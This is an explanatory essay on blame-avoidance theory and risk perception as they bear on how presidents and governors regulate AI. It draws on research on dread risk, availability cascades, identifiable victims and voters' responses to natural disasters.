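# Blame avoidance and the vivid single disaster in how officials regulate AI

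## What does it mean to regulate to avoid blame?

In political science, blame avoidance means choosing the actions that would lose the least support or standing if something went wrong. The claim about artificial intelligence (AI) is that presidents, governors and other elected executives regulate it to escape blame for one dramatic catastrophe that the public could trace to them, rather than to reduce the total harm AI does.

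In an invented example, a governor has the time and money to work on only one of two problems. The first is that criminals might use an AI system to poison a water supply and kill 500 people in a day, which has a 1 in 50 chance of happening in any year. The second is that 200 people a year die in different hospitals of treatable illnesses after following bad medical advice from chatbots. The attack would fill the news for months and lead to an inquiry into why the state had allowed the system on the market. The 200 deaths would never appear together in one story, and few of the families would think of the governor.

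Expected harm is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, summed over all harms. The attack contributes 500 × 1/50, or 10 expected deaths a year, and the chatbots contribute 200. A governor who wanted to minimise expected harm would start with the chatbots, while one who wanted to minimise blame would start with the attack. If the attack could kill 100,000 people at the same odds, it would contribute 2,000 expected deaths a year, and both governors would start with it.

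Attributable harm is harm that the public can trace to a particular decision, product or official. Diffuse harm is spread over many people or years, with no single event that makes it visible. A diffuse harm can become attributable without growing. For example, if a family sues and a court publishes the chat logs, one of the 200 deaths becomes attributable. Until then, the person who died was a statistical life, meaning an unknown person whose death was predicted only as a probability. People also fear some risks more than their probability warrants, especially risks of many deaths at once that they cannot control. Psychologists call these dread risks.

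The claim concerns elected executives, meaning presidents, governors, prime ministers and mayors. Legislators and appointed agency heads are blamed in different ways, because legislators share decisions with many colleagues and agency heads don't stand for election.

### Weaver's argument

The idea goes back to the American political scientist R. Kent Weaver, who argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular actions than about winning credit for popular ones. Most earlier scholars had pictured politicians as seeking credit. Weaver argued that politicians focus on blame because voters have a negativity bias, meaning they are more sensitive to real or potential losses than to gains. Politicians who give one group a benefit and take an equal amount from another therefore lose more support than they gain.

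In *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap*, Weaver (2013) later separated loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more keenly than an equal gain, from negativity bias, the tendency to pay more attention to negative information. Both matter for AI regulation because a voter may weigh a disaster heavily and also be far more likely to hear of it than of the disasters a rule prevented.

Weaver did not think that politicians care about nothing else. They minimise blame and settle for enough credit and good enough policy, because a politician who loses office can pursue neither. "Those who fail to avoid blame are likely to find themselves unemployed," Weaver wrote. The three motives pull in different directions on who bears the costs, on discretion (the freedom to decide case by case) and on leadership:

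| Motive | Costs and benefits | Discretion | Leadership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good policy | Weigh all of them, whoever bears them | Keep it or give it up, whichever gives better results | Lead where the policy deserves it |
| Credit claiming | Favour visible benefits for one's own supporters | Keep it, so as to hand out the benefits in person | Lead on popular measures |
| Blame avoidance | Keep concentrated losses small, even at the price of larger benefits | Give it up where a decision would hurt someone | Follow others, or share the responsibility |

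Officials who want to avoid blame may, surprisingly, give up discretion, as in Weaver's best-known case. In the 1970s and 1980s, the US government increasingly tied federal benefits to inflation, so that they rose automatically. Politicians who mainly wanted credit should have opposed this, because they could no longer announce popular increases. Weaver argued that they would rather lose the credit than keep making a decision they might be blamed for.

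The 1986 article sets out eight strategies:

- *Limit the agenda.* Swiss officials, for whom closer ties with the European Union are a thorny topic, increasingly settle international agreements behind closed doors.
- *Redefine the issue.* A politician who wants higher taxes on the rich talks about asking them to pay their fair share.
- *Throw good money after bad.* A government keeps a failing shipyard open with subsidies so that nobody loses a job.
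- *Pass the buck.* Congress lets a commission choose which military bases to close.
- *Find a scapegoat.* A new governor blames the deficit on the last one.
- *Jump on the bandwagon.* A senator who has fought a bill for months votes for it once it is sure to pass.
- *Circle the wagons.* Party leaders strike a budget deal in private and announce it together, so that voters cannot single anyone out.
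- *Stop me before I kill again.* Legislators tie pensions to inflation so that they can no longer outbid each other before an election.

### Before the event and after it

Christopher Hood, a political scientist who wrote *The Blame Game* (2011), divided tactics for avoiding blame into three types. Presentational strategies try to change what the public believes, through excuses, spin and the timing of announcements. Agency strategies change who holds responsibility, through delegation and reorganisation. Policy strategies change what the government does, through rules and routines that leave an official with less to answer for. A London School of Economics reviewer points out that Hood takes care not to overstate the motive, since politicians and senior managers also claim credit.

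In Hood's account, blame requires that people perceive a loss and see somebody as responsible for it. A flood that nobody could have prevented meets only the first condition. Diffuse harm usually meets neither, so it matters much less than attributable harm to officials trying to avoid blame.

Officials can try to avoid blame both before and after a harmful event, and different tactics suit each stage. *Anticipatory and reactive forms of blame avoidance* (Hinterleitner and Sager, 2016) models the two stages as successive games. In this model, *p* is the probability that a potentially embarrassing matter becomes a public scandal, and *q* is the probability that the scandal then causes the official to lose something, such as a job or a reputation. The official's risk is *p* × *q*. Before the event, an official can lower *p* with policy strategies and lower *q* by delegating, so that other people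 are in line for the blame. Once the scandal has broken, *p* is 1 and the official can only try to lower *q*. By then it is too late for most policy and agency strategies, because an official cannot set them up overnight, or cannot do so credibly. The remaining options are argument, inquiries, symbolic reforms and demoting subordinates.

In this model, officials can delegate only so much, so they cannot prepare for everything and spend most of their effort on the matters with the largest blame risk. They judge that risk by how the press, their opponents and the public would react. Concentrated, immediate losses draw the strongest reaction, especially when they arrive as a focusing event, a sudden and visible event that pushes a problem onto the political agenda. Officials also respond to the threat they perceive, whether or not it is real, so a leader who feels safe may do nothing.

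### One motive, three kinds of rule

Leaders who fear blame sometimes regulate strictly. Hinterleitner and Sager observe that officials with room for judgement can apply a controversial policy more strictly to please constituents. A president who feared an attack carried out with a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time) could order pre-release vetting, in which the government tests or reviews a model before the public can use it.

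The same fear can lead a president to hand the decision to somebody else. Officials who bear the political responsibility for granting early parole to potentially dangerous criminals often rely on expert commissions to back up their decisions. Congress went further in several rounds of military base closures, when a commission's list took effect unless Congress voted to reject it. The AI equivalent would be to let a technical institute, a standards body or private auditors decide which models are safe.

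Blame avoidance may also lead officials to make no rule at all. A president who vets models takes on a share of the responsibility for every model that passes, which would otherwise fall on the company alone. A rule also creates losers, such as firms whose products are delayed, and they know whom to blame. Weaver's 2013 paper describes stalemate as the usual result when American politicians concentrate on blaming each other, because so many people in the system can block a decision. Hinterleitner (2022) found that governments whose institutions spread blame widely have little incentive to address controversial issues during a scandal.

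A calculation with invented numbers shows how one motive produces all three. Suppose a president compares the options by multiplying the yearly chance of an attack by the share of the blame the public would put on the White House. Then suppose a warning shot, a limited AI incident that shows a larger danger is possible, makes doing nothing look negligent and delegation look evasive.

| Option | Chance of attack | Share of blame before the warning shot | Risk of blame before | Share of blame after the warning shot | Risk of blame after |
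|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 2.0% | 20% | 0.40% | 80% | 1.60% |
| Delegated rule | 1.2% | 30% | 0.36% | 60% | 0.72% |
| Strict vetting by the White House | 1.0% | 60% | 0.60% | 60% | 0.60% |

Before the warning shot, the president delegates, although strict vetting would make an attack less likely. If the delegated rule also annoys a few powerful firms, even slightly, having no rule becomes the safest course for the president. After the warning shot, the president chooses strict vetting. The only change is in whom the public would hold responsible for an attack, since the president's motive and the danger are the same as before.

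This flexibility is also the theory's main weakness. If a strict rule, a delegated rule and no rule can all count as blame avoidance, then no decision could count against the theory. It can be tested only if someone works out beforehand which option would expose the official to more blame, and then checks whether the official avoided that option.

### Evidence of a motive

Nobody can observe a motive directly, and blame avoidance is harder to detect than most motives because officials who do it well leave little trace. If they keep a matter off the agenda, there is no scandal to study. Hinterleitner and Sager add that a structure that spreads blame may already have existed. An official may be sheltering behind an agency that a predecessor set up for sound reasons, so delegation that protects an official was not necessarily chosen for that purpose. Welfare researchers have often faced this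 problem. A government that puts a benefit cut in a large package may be hiding the cut, or it may have needed the package to get a majority.

Hinterleitner (2015), in *Reconciling Perspectives on Blame Avoidance Behaviour*, reviewed the literature and concluded that the preconditions and consequences of the behaviour were still largely not understood. Vis (2016), in *Taking Stock of the Comparative Literature on the Role of Blame Avoidance*, examined why politicians making social policy often use blame avoidance strategies where they may not need them. One explanation is that leaders act on an exaggerated idea of the danger. If so, a rule made to avoid blame need not be a response to any real electoral risk.

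*Risk regulation under pressure* (Hood and Rothstein, 2001) examined how organisations in six British systems for regulating risks responded to demands for more openness. Only three of the systems came under substantial pressure. The responses varied, and the overall pattern fitted a mixture of two explanations, that organisations protect themselves from blame in stages and that they carry on according to their own internal logic. Habit is therefore a serious alternative to blame avoidance as an explanation of what governments do.

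Four kinds of evidence can still help show whether officials regulate AI to avoid blame. Timing is the easiest to collect. An order issued a few days after a frightening incident looks like a response to fear of blame, but an official who cared only about expected harm would also act, because the incident provides new information about the danger. Timing is stronger evidence when experts learned nothing new from an incident and the government acted anyway, or when an equally informative study that got no headlines led to no action.

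The wording of a law can also suggest blame avoidance. One sign is a statute that counts only deaths in a single incident and ignores the same number spread over a year, since the public would notice the single incident. Another is a clause that moves the final decision away from the official who signed the law. Neither is conclusive, since legislators may choose a single-incident threshold only because it is easy to enforce.

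Accounts of deliberations, such as memos, testimony and journalists' reports of meetings, are the most direct evidence of motive, but they are also the evidence that the people involved have most reason to shape. An official who describes a past decision to a reporter may be practising reactive blame avoidance.

The strongest evidence that officials regulate to avoid blame comes from choices where the option that draws less blame does more harm. Suppose a medical AI system would save 1,000 lives a year and cause 20 deaths that families could trace to it. An official who keeps it off the market prevents those 20 deaths, but the net loss is 980 lives a year. It is hard to explain that choice as an attempt to reduce harm unless the official doubted the estimates. Hinterleitner and Sager propose a version of this test for whole fields of policy. Researchers can compare fields that differ in blame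 risk to see whether the riskier ones have more arrangements that deflect blame, or they can trace an existing arrangement back to the decisions that created it.

The desire for credit complicates all four. Most steps to avoid future blame are quiet and give the official no chance to boast, so a signing ceremony with cameras suggests a leader who wants credit. But the ceremony may also protect the leader from blame, by creating a record of action to point to after a disaster.

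Weaver's theory assumes that voters punish losses regardless of who causes them, which may not hold in American politics. Amitai and Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2024) argue in *Blame avoidance in polarized societies*, a chapter of the Oxford volume *The Politics and Governance of Blame*, that where supporters of rival parties strongly dislike each other, elections become contests over identity rather than policies and outcomes, and blame may work quite differently. A president whose supporters would blame the other party for any AI disaster has less to fear from one, and so less reason to regulate to prevent it.

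## Why does one dramatic disaster weigh more than the same harm spread out?

A leader who fears blame has to guess which harms will anger people, and the number of deaths is a poor guide. In the late 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues asked several groups of Americans to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Experts in risk assessment ranked nuclear power twentieth, but members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, ranked it first, even though they expected it to kill fewer people in an average year than anything else on the list.

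### Dread and unfamiliarity

Slovic's group used what became known as the psychometric method to find out what laypeople were reacting to. Participants rated every hazard on nine scales, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, how new it is, and whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers. Laypeople and experts gave similar ratings, and nuclear power scored at or near the bad end of every scale. The two groups seem to have agreed on what nuclear power was like but disagreed on how much those features should count as risk.

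Ratings of hazards on different scales tend to move together. For example, people usually think that a hazard they feel unable to control could also kill many at once. Factor analysis is a statistical technique that replaces each group of scales that move together with a single score, called a factor. In *Perception of risk* (1987), Slovic mapped 81 hazards on two main factors drawn from 18 scales. The first factor, dread, combines lack of control, fatal consequences, the potential for catastrophe and an unfair split of risks and benefits. The second, unfamiliarity, which Slovic called "unknown risk", covers hazards that are new, hard to observe, poorly understood or slow to cause harm.

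| | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Low dread | Bicycles, swimming pools | Microwave ovens, fluoride in water |
| High dread | Handguns, coal-mining accidents | Radioactive waste, nuclear reactor accidents |

Dread was the better predictor of how strictly people wanted the government to regulate a hazard. The more they dreaded a hazard, the riskier they judged it. Experts' judgements of risk followed annual deaths much more closely than the public's did. Researchers collected the ratings again in 1987 and got similar results.

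Behaviour is a stronger test than ratings, because people give up nothing when they rate a risk. In July 2005, bombs killed 52 people on three London underground trains and a bus. *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* (Ayton, Murray and Hampton, 2019) compared travel afterwards with forecasts based on other years. Up to the following March, underground journeys were 7.1% below the forecast and bicycle journeys were 10.6% above it. London's cyclists suffered 214 more casualties than expected in the second half of 2005. Cycling there killed about 16 times as many people per trip as the underground, so anyone who switched out of fear increased their risk of dying.

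The evidence that fear after an attack leads to more road deaths is mixed. Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that fear of flying after September 11 caused about 1,600 extra road deaths in the United States, but that estimate is disputed. Road deaths in Spain did not rise after the Madrid train bombings of 2004. Fear seems to change how people travel only where they have another way to make the trip.

Researchers who survey people about AI mostly ask how worried they are and seldom use Slovic's scales, so AI's place on his map of hazards is partly a guess. An attack with a weapon that an AI system had helped to design would have almost every feature of a dreaded, unfamiliar hazard. Bad medical advice from a chatbot looks more like alcohol or smoking, because people choose to use the product and it harms them one at a time. On that basis, we would expect people to want stricter rules against the attack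 than against the bad advice.

People's reported worries do not fit this pattern neatly. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Participants who read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity became more concerned about catastrophe, but they remained more worried about harms AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. One likely reason is that catastrophe still seemed improbable to them, and a serious incident could quickly change that.

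### What an accident signals

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident killed nobody directly, yet it led to stricter rules and higher costs for the whole nuclear industry. Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984), in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, argued that people treat accidents as signals of future trouble. An accident's signal value is how much it changes people's beliefs about the chance and seriousness of later ones. A train wreck may kill many passengers yet have little effect beyond their families and friends, because everyone already knows that trains sometimes crash. A small accident at a nuclear plant or a genetics laboratory can alarm a whole country. In Slovic's work, signal value rises with dread and unfamiliarity.

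A strong reaction to a small accident may be reasonable. Suppose people think there is a 10% chance that a new kind of AI system is dangerous. A dangerous system would have a 50% chance of causing a small fatal incident in a given year, and a safe one would have a 1% chance. If an incident occurs, the chance that the system is dangerous rises to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.009), or about 85%. Even if the incident killed only two people, the public has learned a great deal from it. In Slovic's terms, such a warning shot has a high signal value.

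Two hundred deaths in different hospitals could show that a product was dangerous just as well as a single disaster could, if somebody collected the records and connected them. Until then, the deaths have no signal value, because nobody has seen a pattern.

### Probability neglect

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, described a less reasonable response in *Probability Neglect* (2002). When a possible outcome stirs strong emotion, people concentrate on how bad it would be and pay little attention to how likely it is. Sunstein drew on an experiment by the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people what they would pay to avoid either losing $20 or receiving a painful electric shock:

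| Outcome to avoid | Typical payment at a 1% chance | Typical payment at a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

The amount people would pay to avoid losing money roughly followed the odds of the loss, but when the chance of an electric shock was 99 times as large, they would pay less than 50% more to avoid it. Sunstein also asked law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water, and they offered far less than ten times as much when the risk was ten times as large.

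If voters respond to AI in this way, they may demand about as much protection from an attack with a 1 in 5,000 chance as from one with a 1 in 50 chance. A leader who feared blame would then have no reason to care which estimate was right. But neglecting probability can also lead people to treat a small chance as zero. Sunstein later suggested this helps explain why many people showed little concern about global warming. The same danger can therefore get too little attention for years and then too much after an incident.

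### How alarm spreads

Sunstein and the economist Timur Kuran explained how such a change can take hold of a whole society in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). They began with the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. An availability cascade is a process in which talk about a danger makes it seem more plausible, which produces more talk. It runs roughly as follows:

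1. An event, or a report of one, gives people a vivid example of a danger.
2. Journalists repeat it, and so do activists or firms that gain from attention to it. Kuran and Sunstein call these people availability entrepreneurs.
3. People who know little about the subject see that others are worried and take this as evidence. This is an informational cascade.
4. People who doubt the danger keep quiet, because they would look callous or corrupt if they spoke. This is a reputational cascade.
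5. With fewer doubters in public, the danger seems better established, and coverage grows.
6. Voters demand action, and politicians who have doubts of their own have reason to hide them.

Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, beside an old chemical dump. Residents began to campaign in 1978 over illnesses they blamed on the waste. President Jimmy Carter declared an emergency that year and another in 1980, and Congress then passed the Superfund law to clean up toxic sites across the country. Kuran and Sunstein argued that the scientific evidence of serious harm to residents was weak, and that the cascade had turned a local problem into a national priority.

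For an elected executive, step 4 matters most. A governor who thinks an alarm is exaggerated takes more personal risk by saying so than by signing a bill, whatever the evidence. But a cascade can also spread a true belief, and Kuran and Sunstein accept that some cascades draw attention to dangers governments have ignored. It is easy to call a scare a cascade after experts have rejected it, but much harder to tell during one whether the alarm is mistaken. Slovic has also resisted the idea that the public is merely making errors, since people may have good reason to care about fairness and control as well as deaths.

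Another theory does not assume that people hide their doubts. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) asked why events that technical experts consider minor often cause great public concern and have large effects on society and the economy. They argued that news media, institutions and social groups pass on information about a hazard and can strengthen or weaken the response to it at each stage. This theory can explain why some hazards are neglected and others cause alarm, but because it can explain either result, it is hard to test.

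### The victim with a name

Disasters often turn statistical lives into particular people. The economist Thomas Schelling described the difference in a 1968 essay, *The Life You Save May Be Your Own*. Schelling wrote that if a six-year-old girl needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will keep her alive until Christmas, strangers will swamp the post office with small gifts. But if hospitals will deteriorate without a sales tax and slightly more patients will die, "not many will drop a tear or reach for their checkbooks."

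Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”*, tested four of the ways an identified victim differs from a statistical one. People know more about an identified victim, the victim's death is usually certain without help, and rescuers act after the harm has struck rather than before. The identified victim is also the whole group at risk, so a rescue saves 100% of it. A plane crash has this last feature too, and 120 dead out of 120 on board seems worse than 120 out of the millions who fly.

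In their first study, 127 students and shoppers judged pairs of invented situations, and no money changed hands. Describing the victim made no difference. Only the share of the group that a programme could save had a consistent effect. When asked to compare saving 25 people out of 25 at a single road junction with saving 25 of the 50,000 who die on American roads each year, 51% of participants thought the first more important and about one in ten thought the opposite. A second study, of 121 visitors to Pittsburgh's airport, again found support only for this effect, and that result was borderline. Participants did not favour rescue over prevention, and in the first study those who rated the situations one by one leaned towards prevention.

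Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, gave 76 students $10 each and took it back from half of them at random. Each student who kept the money could share it with one who had lost theirs. Some drew their partner's number before deciding how much to give, and others drew it immediately afterwards. Nobody learned who their partner was. Those who drew the number first gave $3.42 on average, and the others gave $2.12.

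Small and Loewenstein also asked 234 people in Pittsburgh to donate from the $5 they had just earned for a survey. The money would help Habitat for Humanity build a house for one of four families. People who were told by letter that the charity had already chosen the family gave $2.93 on average, while those told that it had yet to choose gave $2.33. Neither letter identified the family.

In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) paid people on a Pennsylvania campus $5 for a survey and invited them to give some of it to Save the Children. People who saw a picture and short description of one girl gave $2.83 on average, while those who read statistics about hunger in Africa gave $1.17. When the researchers told people about this difference before they gave, gifts to the girl fell to $1.36 and gifts in response to the statistics hardly changed. In another version,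 donors gave $2.38 for the girl alone, $1.14 for the statistics and $1.43 when they saw both. If officials and voters behave like these donors, statistics about scattered deaths will weaken their response to a single victim without creating much concern for the other victims.

### Later tests of the effect

Later, larger studies have cast serious doubt on these results. Lee and Feeley's 2016 meta-analysis pooled 41 effects and found an average correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and how much help people gave. Identification therefore accounts for about a quarter of one per cent of the variation in helping. The effect appeared mainly with a single victim, especially a photographed child who was poor and not to blame. In the largest study, with 12,802 participants, the correlation was 0.004.

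Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, reanalysed the same data, found signs that researchers had published positive results more readily than negative ones, and put the average correlation at 0.002. They also ran a new version of the experiment with the girl and the statistics and found no effect. By their estimate, identification explains at most 0.3% of the variation in giving. The FLoRA Replication Atlas, an online database, lists their experiment as the only replication of *Sympathy and callousness*. Other researchers repeated a related experiment with 1,835 Americans, who offered no more for one sick child than for eight.

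The effect may be lost between feeling and acting. In *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (2024), a picture of a child made people feel more but did not make them more willing to donate. *The elusive power of the individual victim* (2018) found that an appeal about one victim did no better than an appeal about many at raising donations, volunteering or support for policies, the outcome closest to regulation.

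*Helping one or helping many*, a meta-analysis of 95 samples and 13,259 people, found that larger groups of victims receive less help, although it could inherit the bias of the published studies it draws on. Small (2010) observes that chronic destitution moves people less than sudden devastation, so diffuse harm would draw less sympathy even if victims' names and faces made no difference.

Donations are also a weak proxy for blame. Parents of teenagers who died after long conversations with chatbots have sued and testified to legislators, and they can bring blame on a company or an official whether or not they lead strangers to donate more.

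### Many deaths at once

Perhaps people simply think it is worse for many to die together. Catastrophe aversion means preferring that deaths not happen all at once, when the expected number is the same. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) illustrates this with the American president and vice-president, who do not travel together. If each plane has a 1 in 1,000 chance of crashing, the expected number of deaths is 0.002 whether they share a plane or not. If they share one, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that both die. Flying separately reduces that chance to 1 in 1,000,000 but creates about a 2 in 1,000 chance that one of them dies.

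Concentrating a risk can be better than spreading it. Schelling imagined a family of four who must choose among four planes, one of which is defective. If they each take a different plane, one of them is certain to die and the other three will grieve. If they fly together, they have a 3 in 4 chance of all surviving.

Risk analysts have often assumed that the public is averse to catastrophe. A common formula counts an accident with *N* deaths as *N*<sup>α</sup> separate deaths, where α is greater than 1. With α at 1.2, one accident that kills 500 counts as about 1,730 deaths. For the governor choosing between the water attack and the chatbots, this raises the attack's weight from 10 deaths a year to about 35, so the chatbots still come first. α would have to be almost 1.5 for the attack to come first.

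Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff wanted to abandon such formulas. They argued that no function of the number of deaths could predict an accident's social impact, because so much depended on what the accident signalled. When they asked several hundred students which kinds of accident to reduce, the students did not put the large, rare ones first.

Rheinberger and Treich's review of similar studies found the same pattern. Of its 19 results, 13 show catastrophe acceptance, a preference for the riskier spread of deaths, and only three show aversion. The other three are mixed, often because the wording changed people's answers. In a problem by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 600 people are expected to die of a disease. One programme leaves 400 dead. The other gives a 1 in 3 chance that nobody dies and a 2 in 3 chance that all 600 do. 78% of people chose the gamble when the question described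 the outcomes as deaths, but 72% chose the certain option when it described the same outcomes as lives saved.

Rheinberger and Treich acknowledge that these studies have limits. The choices were hypothetical, most involved fewer than 1,000 deaths, and researchers usually told participants to ignore wider harm to society. An AI catastrophe could kill far more people. Sunstein has argued that preventing a one in a million chance of 200 million deaths deserves priority over preventing 200 certain deaths, although the expected deaths are equal, because losing 200 million people would also harm society in ways beyond the deaths themselves.

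The studies also cannot detect signal value, which is the evidence an accident gives that a risk was misjudged, because participants already know the exact odds. So people may be indifferent to the number of deaths in an accident when answering a questionnaire and still react far more strongly to one real AI attack than to the same deaths spread over a year.

### From feelings to rules

Dread and signal value have held up better as explanations than the identified victim effect or a general aversion to many deaths at once. For a worried leader, the number killed therefore matters less than whether the disaster looks new, uncontrollable and likely to happen again. An AI incident that kills few people could do more political damage than a familiar kind of accident that kills many.

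Some officials are more averse to catastrophe than the public is. In *Estimating Farmer's risk aversion*, Momal questioned a panel of nuclear safety professionals and found that they tended to give large accidents extra weight. Dutch guidelines for hazardous sites do the same. An accident that could kill 100 or more people must be 100 times less likely than one that could kill 10 or more, although it is only 10 times as deadly. Fear of blame could explain such a rule, but so could a belief that large accidents do more damage to the rest of society.

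Participants in the donation experiments did not have to answer to the public for their decisions. Jenni and Loewenstein came closer to that situation by asking some of their airport visitors to imagine running a hospital with a tight budget. Some imagined refusing an expensive treatment that had a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving a child with lead poisoning, who then died. Others imagined refusing to pay for lead tests for every child in the area, where there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that any child would be exposed to a fatal dose, and a child later died. Those who refused the treatment felt more responsible. A real administrator who wanted to avoid that feeling would pay for the treatment and cancel the tests, and the parents of an untested child might not know that anyone had made a choice.

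## Do voters punish leaders for disasters and reward them for prevention?

Fear of blame gives a leader a reason to prevent an AI catastrophe only if voters would punish the leader for failing to. No leader has yet faced an election after such a catastrophe, so the best evidence comes from storms, floods and droughts. These occur regardless of who is in office, and researchers can compare how places voted after different amounts of damage and different government responses.

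### Relief and preparedness

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, combined records of votes, disaster damage and federal spending for 3,141 American counties and county equivalents across the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They divided the spending into relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood control and training for firefighters. Their statistical model compared each county with itself over time and controlled for anything that affected the whole country in a given year.

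Voters rewarded disaster relief. If relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person over the three years before an election, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points there, or about one extra vote for every $27,000 spent. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes. Disaster damage had no clear effect either, although the estimates pointed towards a small loss for the president's party.

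Preparedness spending nevertheless saved much more than it cost. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a 1% increase over two election cycles, which cost about $6.7 million, reduced damage in the following cycle by 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so the saving was about $49.4 million, or $7.37 for each dollar spent. Flood defences also reduce damage in later cycles, though they wear out. Assuming that they lose 6% of their value a year and an interest rate of 4%, Healy and Malhotra estimated a total saving of about $15 per dollar. This is an average, and the next dollar might save less if the government had already paid for the most urgent projects. Even so, between 1985 and 2004 the federal government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

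Voters ignored even preparedness projects that began and ended within a single term, so their indifference doesn't seem to come from the benefits arriving after the president has left office. Healy and Malhotra found more support for the explanation that voters respond to money they receive personally. Relief won votes when it went directly to individuals, but not when it paid for things like clearing debris for a whole town. Healy and Malhotra also suggest that voters cannot easily reward prevention because they never see the damage it prevented.

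These results fit poorly with the claim that leaders regulate AI out of fear of a catastrophe. A president who expected voters to behave this way would do little beforehand and send generous help afterwards. Fear of blame can even push policy in that direction. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency told Healy and Malhotra that the government had moved towards relief partly because of criticism after the Loma Prieta earthquake of 1989 and Hurricane Andrew in 1992. Critics had focused on its failures to help victims, so the way to avoid more criticism was to help them.

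AI may be different for two reasons. Voters learn little from another storm because storms are familiar, but they would learn a lot from a new kind of attack. Rules for AI are also easier to notice than flood defences, because a president can sign them in front of cameras and the firms they restrict will complain in public.

### Presidents, governors and requests for help

When a disaster strikes an American state, only the governor can request a presidential disaster declaration, which opens the way to federal aid, and only the president can grant it. Responsibility for each step is therefore unusually clear. Gasper and Reeves (2011), in *Make It Rain?*, used this division of roles to test whether voters blame the right person. They studied county votes in governors' elections from 1970 to 2006 and presidential elections from 1972 to 2004, along with weather damage, declarations and refusals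 in the six months before each election.

| Event before the election | Change in the governor's vote share | Change in the vote share of the president's party |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 of weather damage per 10,000 people | −1.3 points | −0.25 points |
| The president grants a declaration for the county | +4.0 points | +0.5 points |
| The president refuses the governor's request | +2.7 points | −0.9 points |

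Gasper and Reeves found that voters punished leaders for bad weather but cared more about how they responded. For governors, the gain in votes from one disaster declaration exceeded the loss from weather damage in every case in the data. For presidents, it did so in all but the most extreme cases. Gasper and Reeves conclude that both may therefore have too little reason to invest in prevention.

The refusals matter most for blame avoidance. A refusal delivers no aid, yet the president's party lost almost a point after one and the governor gained nearly three. Voters seem to have punished a decision they could trace to one person. Asking was also an easy way for a governor to move responsibility to Washington, and it helped the governor even when the request failed. If the same is true of AI, a governor who publicly asks for federal protection from a dangerous system is politically safer than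 one who stays silent, whether or not the protection arrives.

County results cannot show why individuals voted as they did. Few voters follow disaster requests closely, though Gasper and Reeves think journalists and rival politicians probably spread the news. Presidents also choose which requests to grant, and Healy and Malhotra found that counties that had supported the president's party received more relief. Some of the apparent reward may therefore reflect relief going to places that already favoured that party. The two studies also disagree about governors. Healy and Malhotra found that voters did not reward them for federal spending. Perhaps people notice a declaration more than the money that follows.

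### The 1916 shark attacks

In the summer of 1916, a few months before Woodrow Wilson stood for re-election as president, sharks killed four people in New Jersey. In *Blind Retrospection*, Achen and Bartels argued that voters regularly punish governments for events beyond their control, including droughts, floods and these attacks. They compared the vote in four beach counties with the vote in the rest of the state, allowing for how each county had voted in 1912, and found that Wilson lost about 3 percentage points in the beach counties. If voters do behave this way, leaders may have reason to fear blame even for events they cannot control.

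Fowler and Hall (2017), in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, challenged this in four ways:

- *Other attacks.* They collected all 97 fatal shark attacks recorded in the United States between 1872 and 2012. An attack cost the president's party about half a point in the county where it happened, which they could not distinguish from zero.
- *Other methods.* They reran the New Jersey analysis in 396 ways, changing choices such as which counties to count as affected. In 74% of these versions the result was not statistically significant.
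- *Towns.* Achen and Bartels had also compared towns in one county, leaving out Sea Side Park because they believed it had split in two. When Fowler and Hall put it back, Wilson's estimated loss in the beach towns fell from 12.8 points to 5.6. Across all four counties, beach towns voted no differently from towns nearby.
- *Elections without sharks.* They compared coastal and inland counties in 593 state elections for president where there had been no recent fatal attack. In 32% of them, the gap was as large as the one in New Jersey.

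Achen and Bartels (2018) replied in *Statistics as If Politics Mattered* that they had never claimed that shark attacks in general affect elections. The 1916 attacks emptied the resorts, where about 75% of rooms were vacant at the height of the season, and led people to explicitly blame Wilson for not solving the problem. Most shark attacks have neither effect. Achen and Bartels also went back to the archives on Sea Side Park and argued that people in the settlement next door had voted there in 1912, because reaching their official polling place meant a trip of more than 11 miles with two train connections. The settlement then became a separate borough, so the 1912 and 1916 figures for Sea Side Park covered different voters.

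Achen and Bartels answer the objection about the town well, but not the one about elections without sharks. They say that coastal counties differ from inland ones for many well-known reasons. That is true, but it also makes a 3-point gap in one state weak evidence that sharks affected the vote. The evidence does not support the claim that voters punish leaders for any misfortune, but it does support the narrower claim that voters may punish a leader when an event harms them and somebody persuades them that the leader is responsible. The 1916 election cannot prove the narrower claim, but it fits what Gasper and Reeves found about refused requests.

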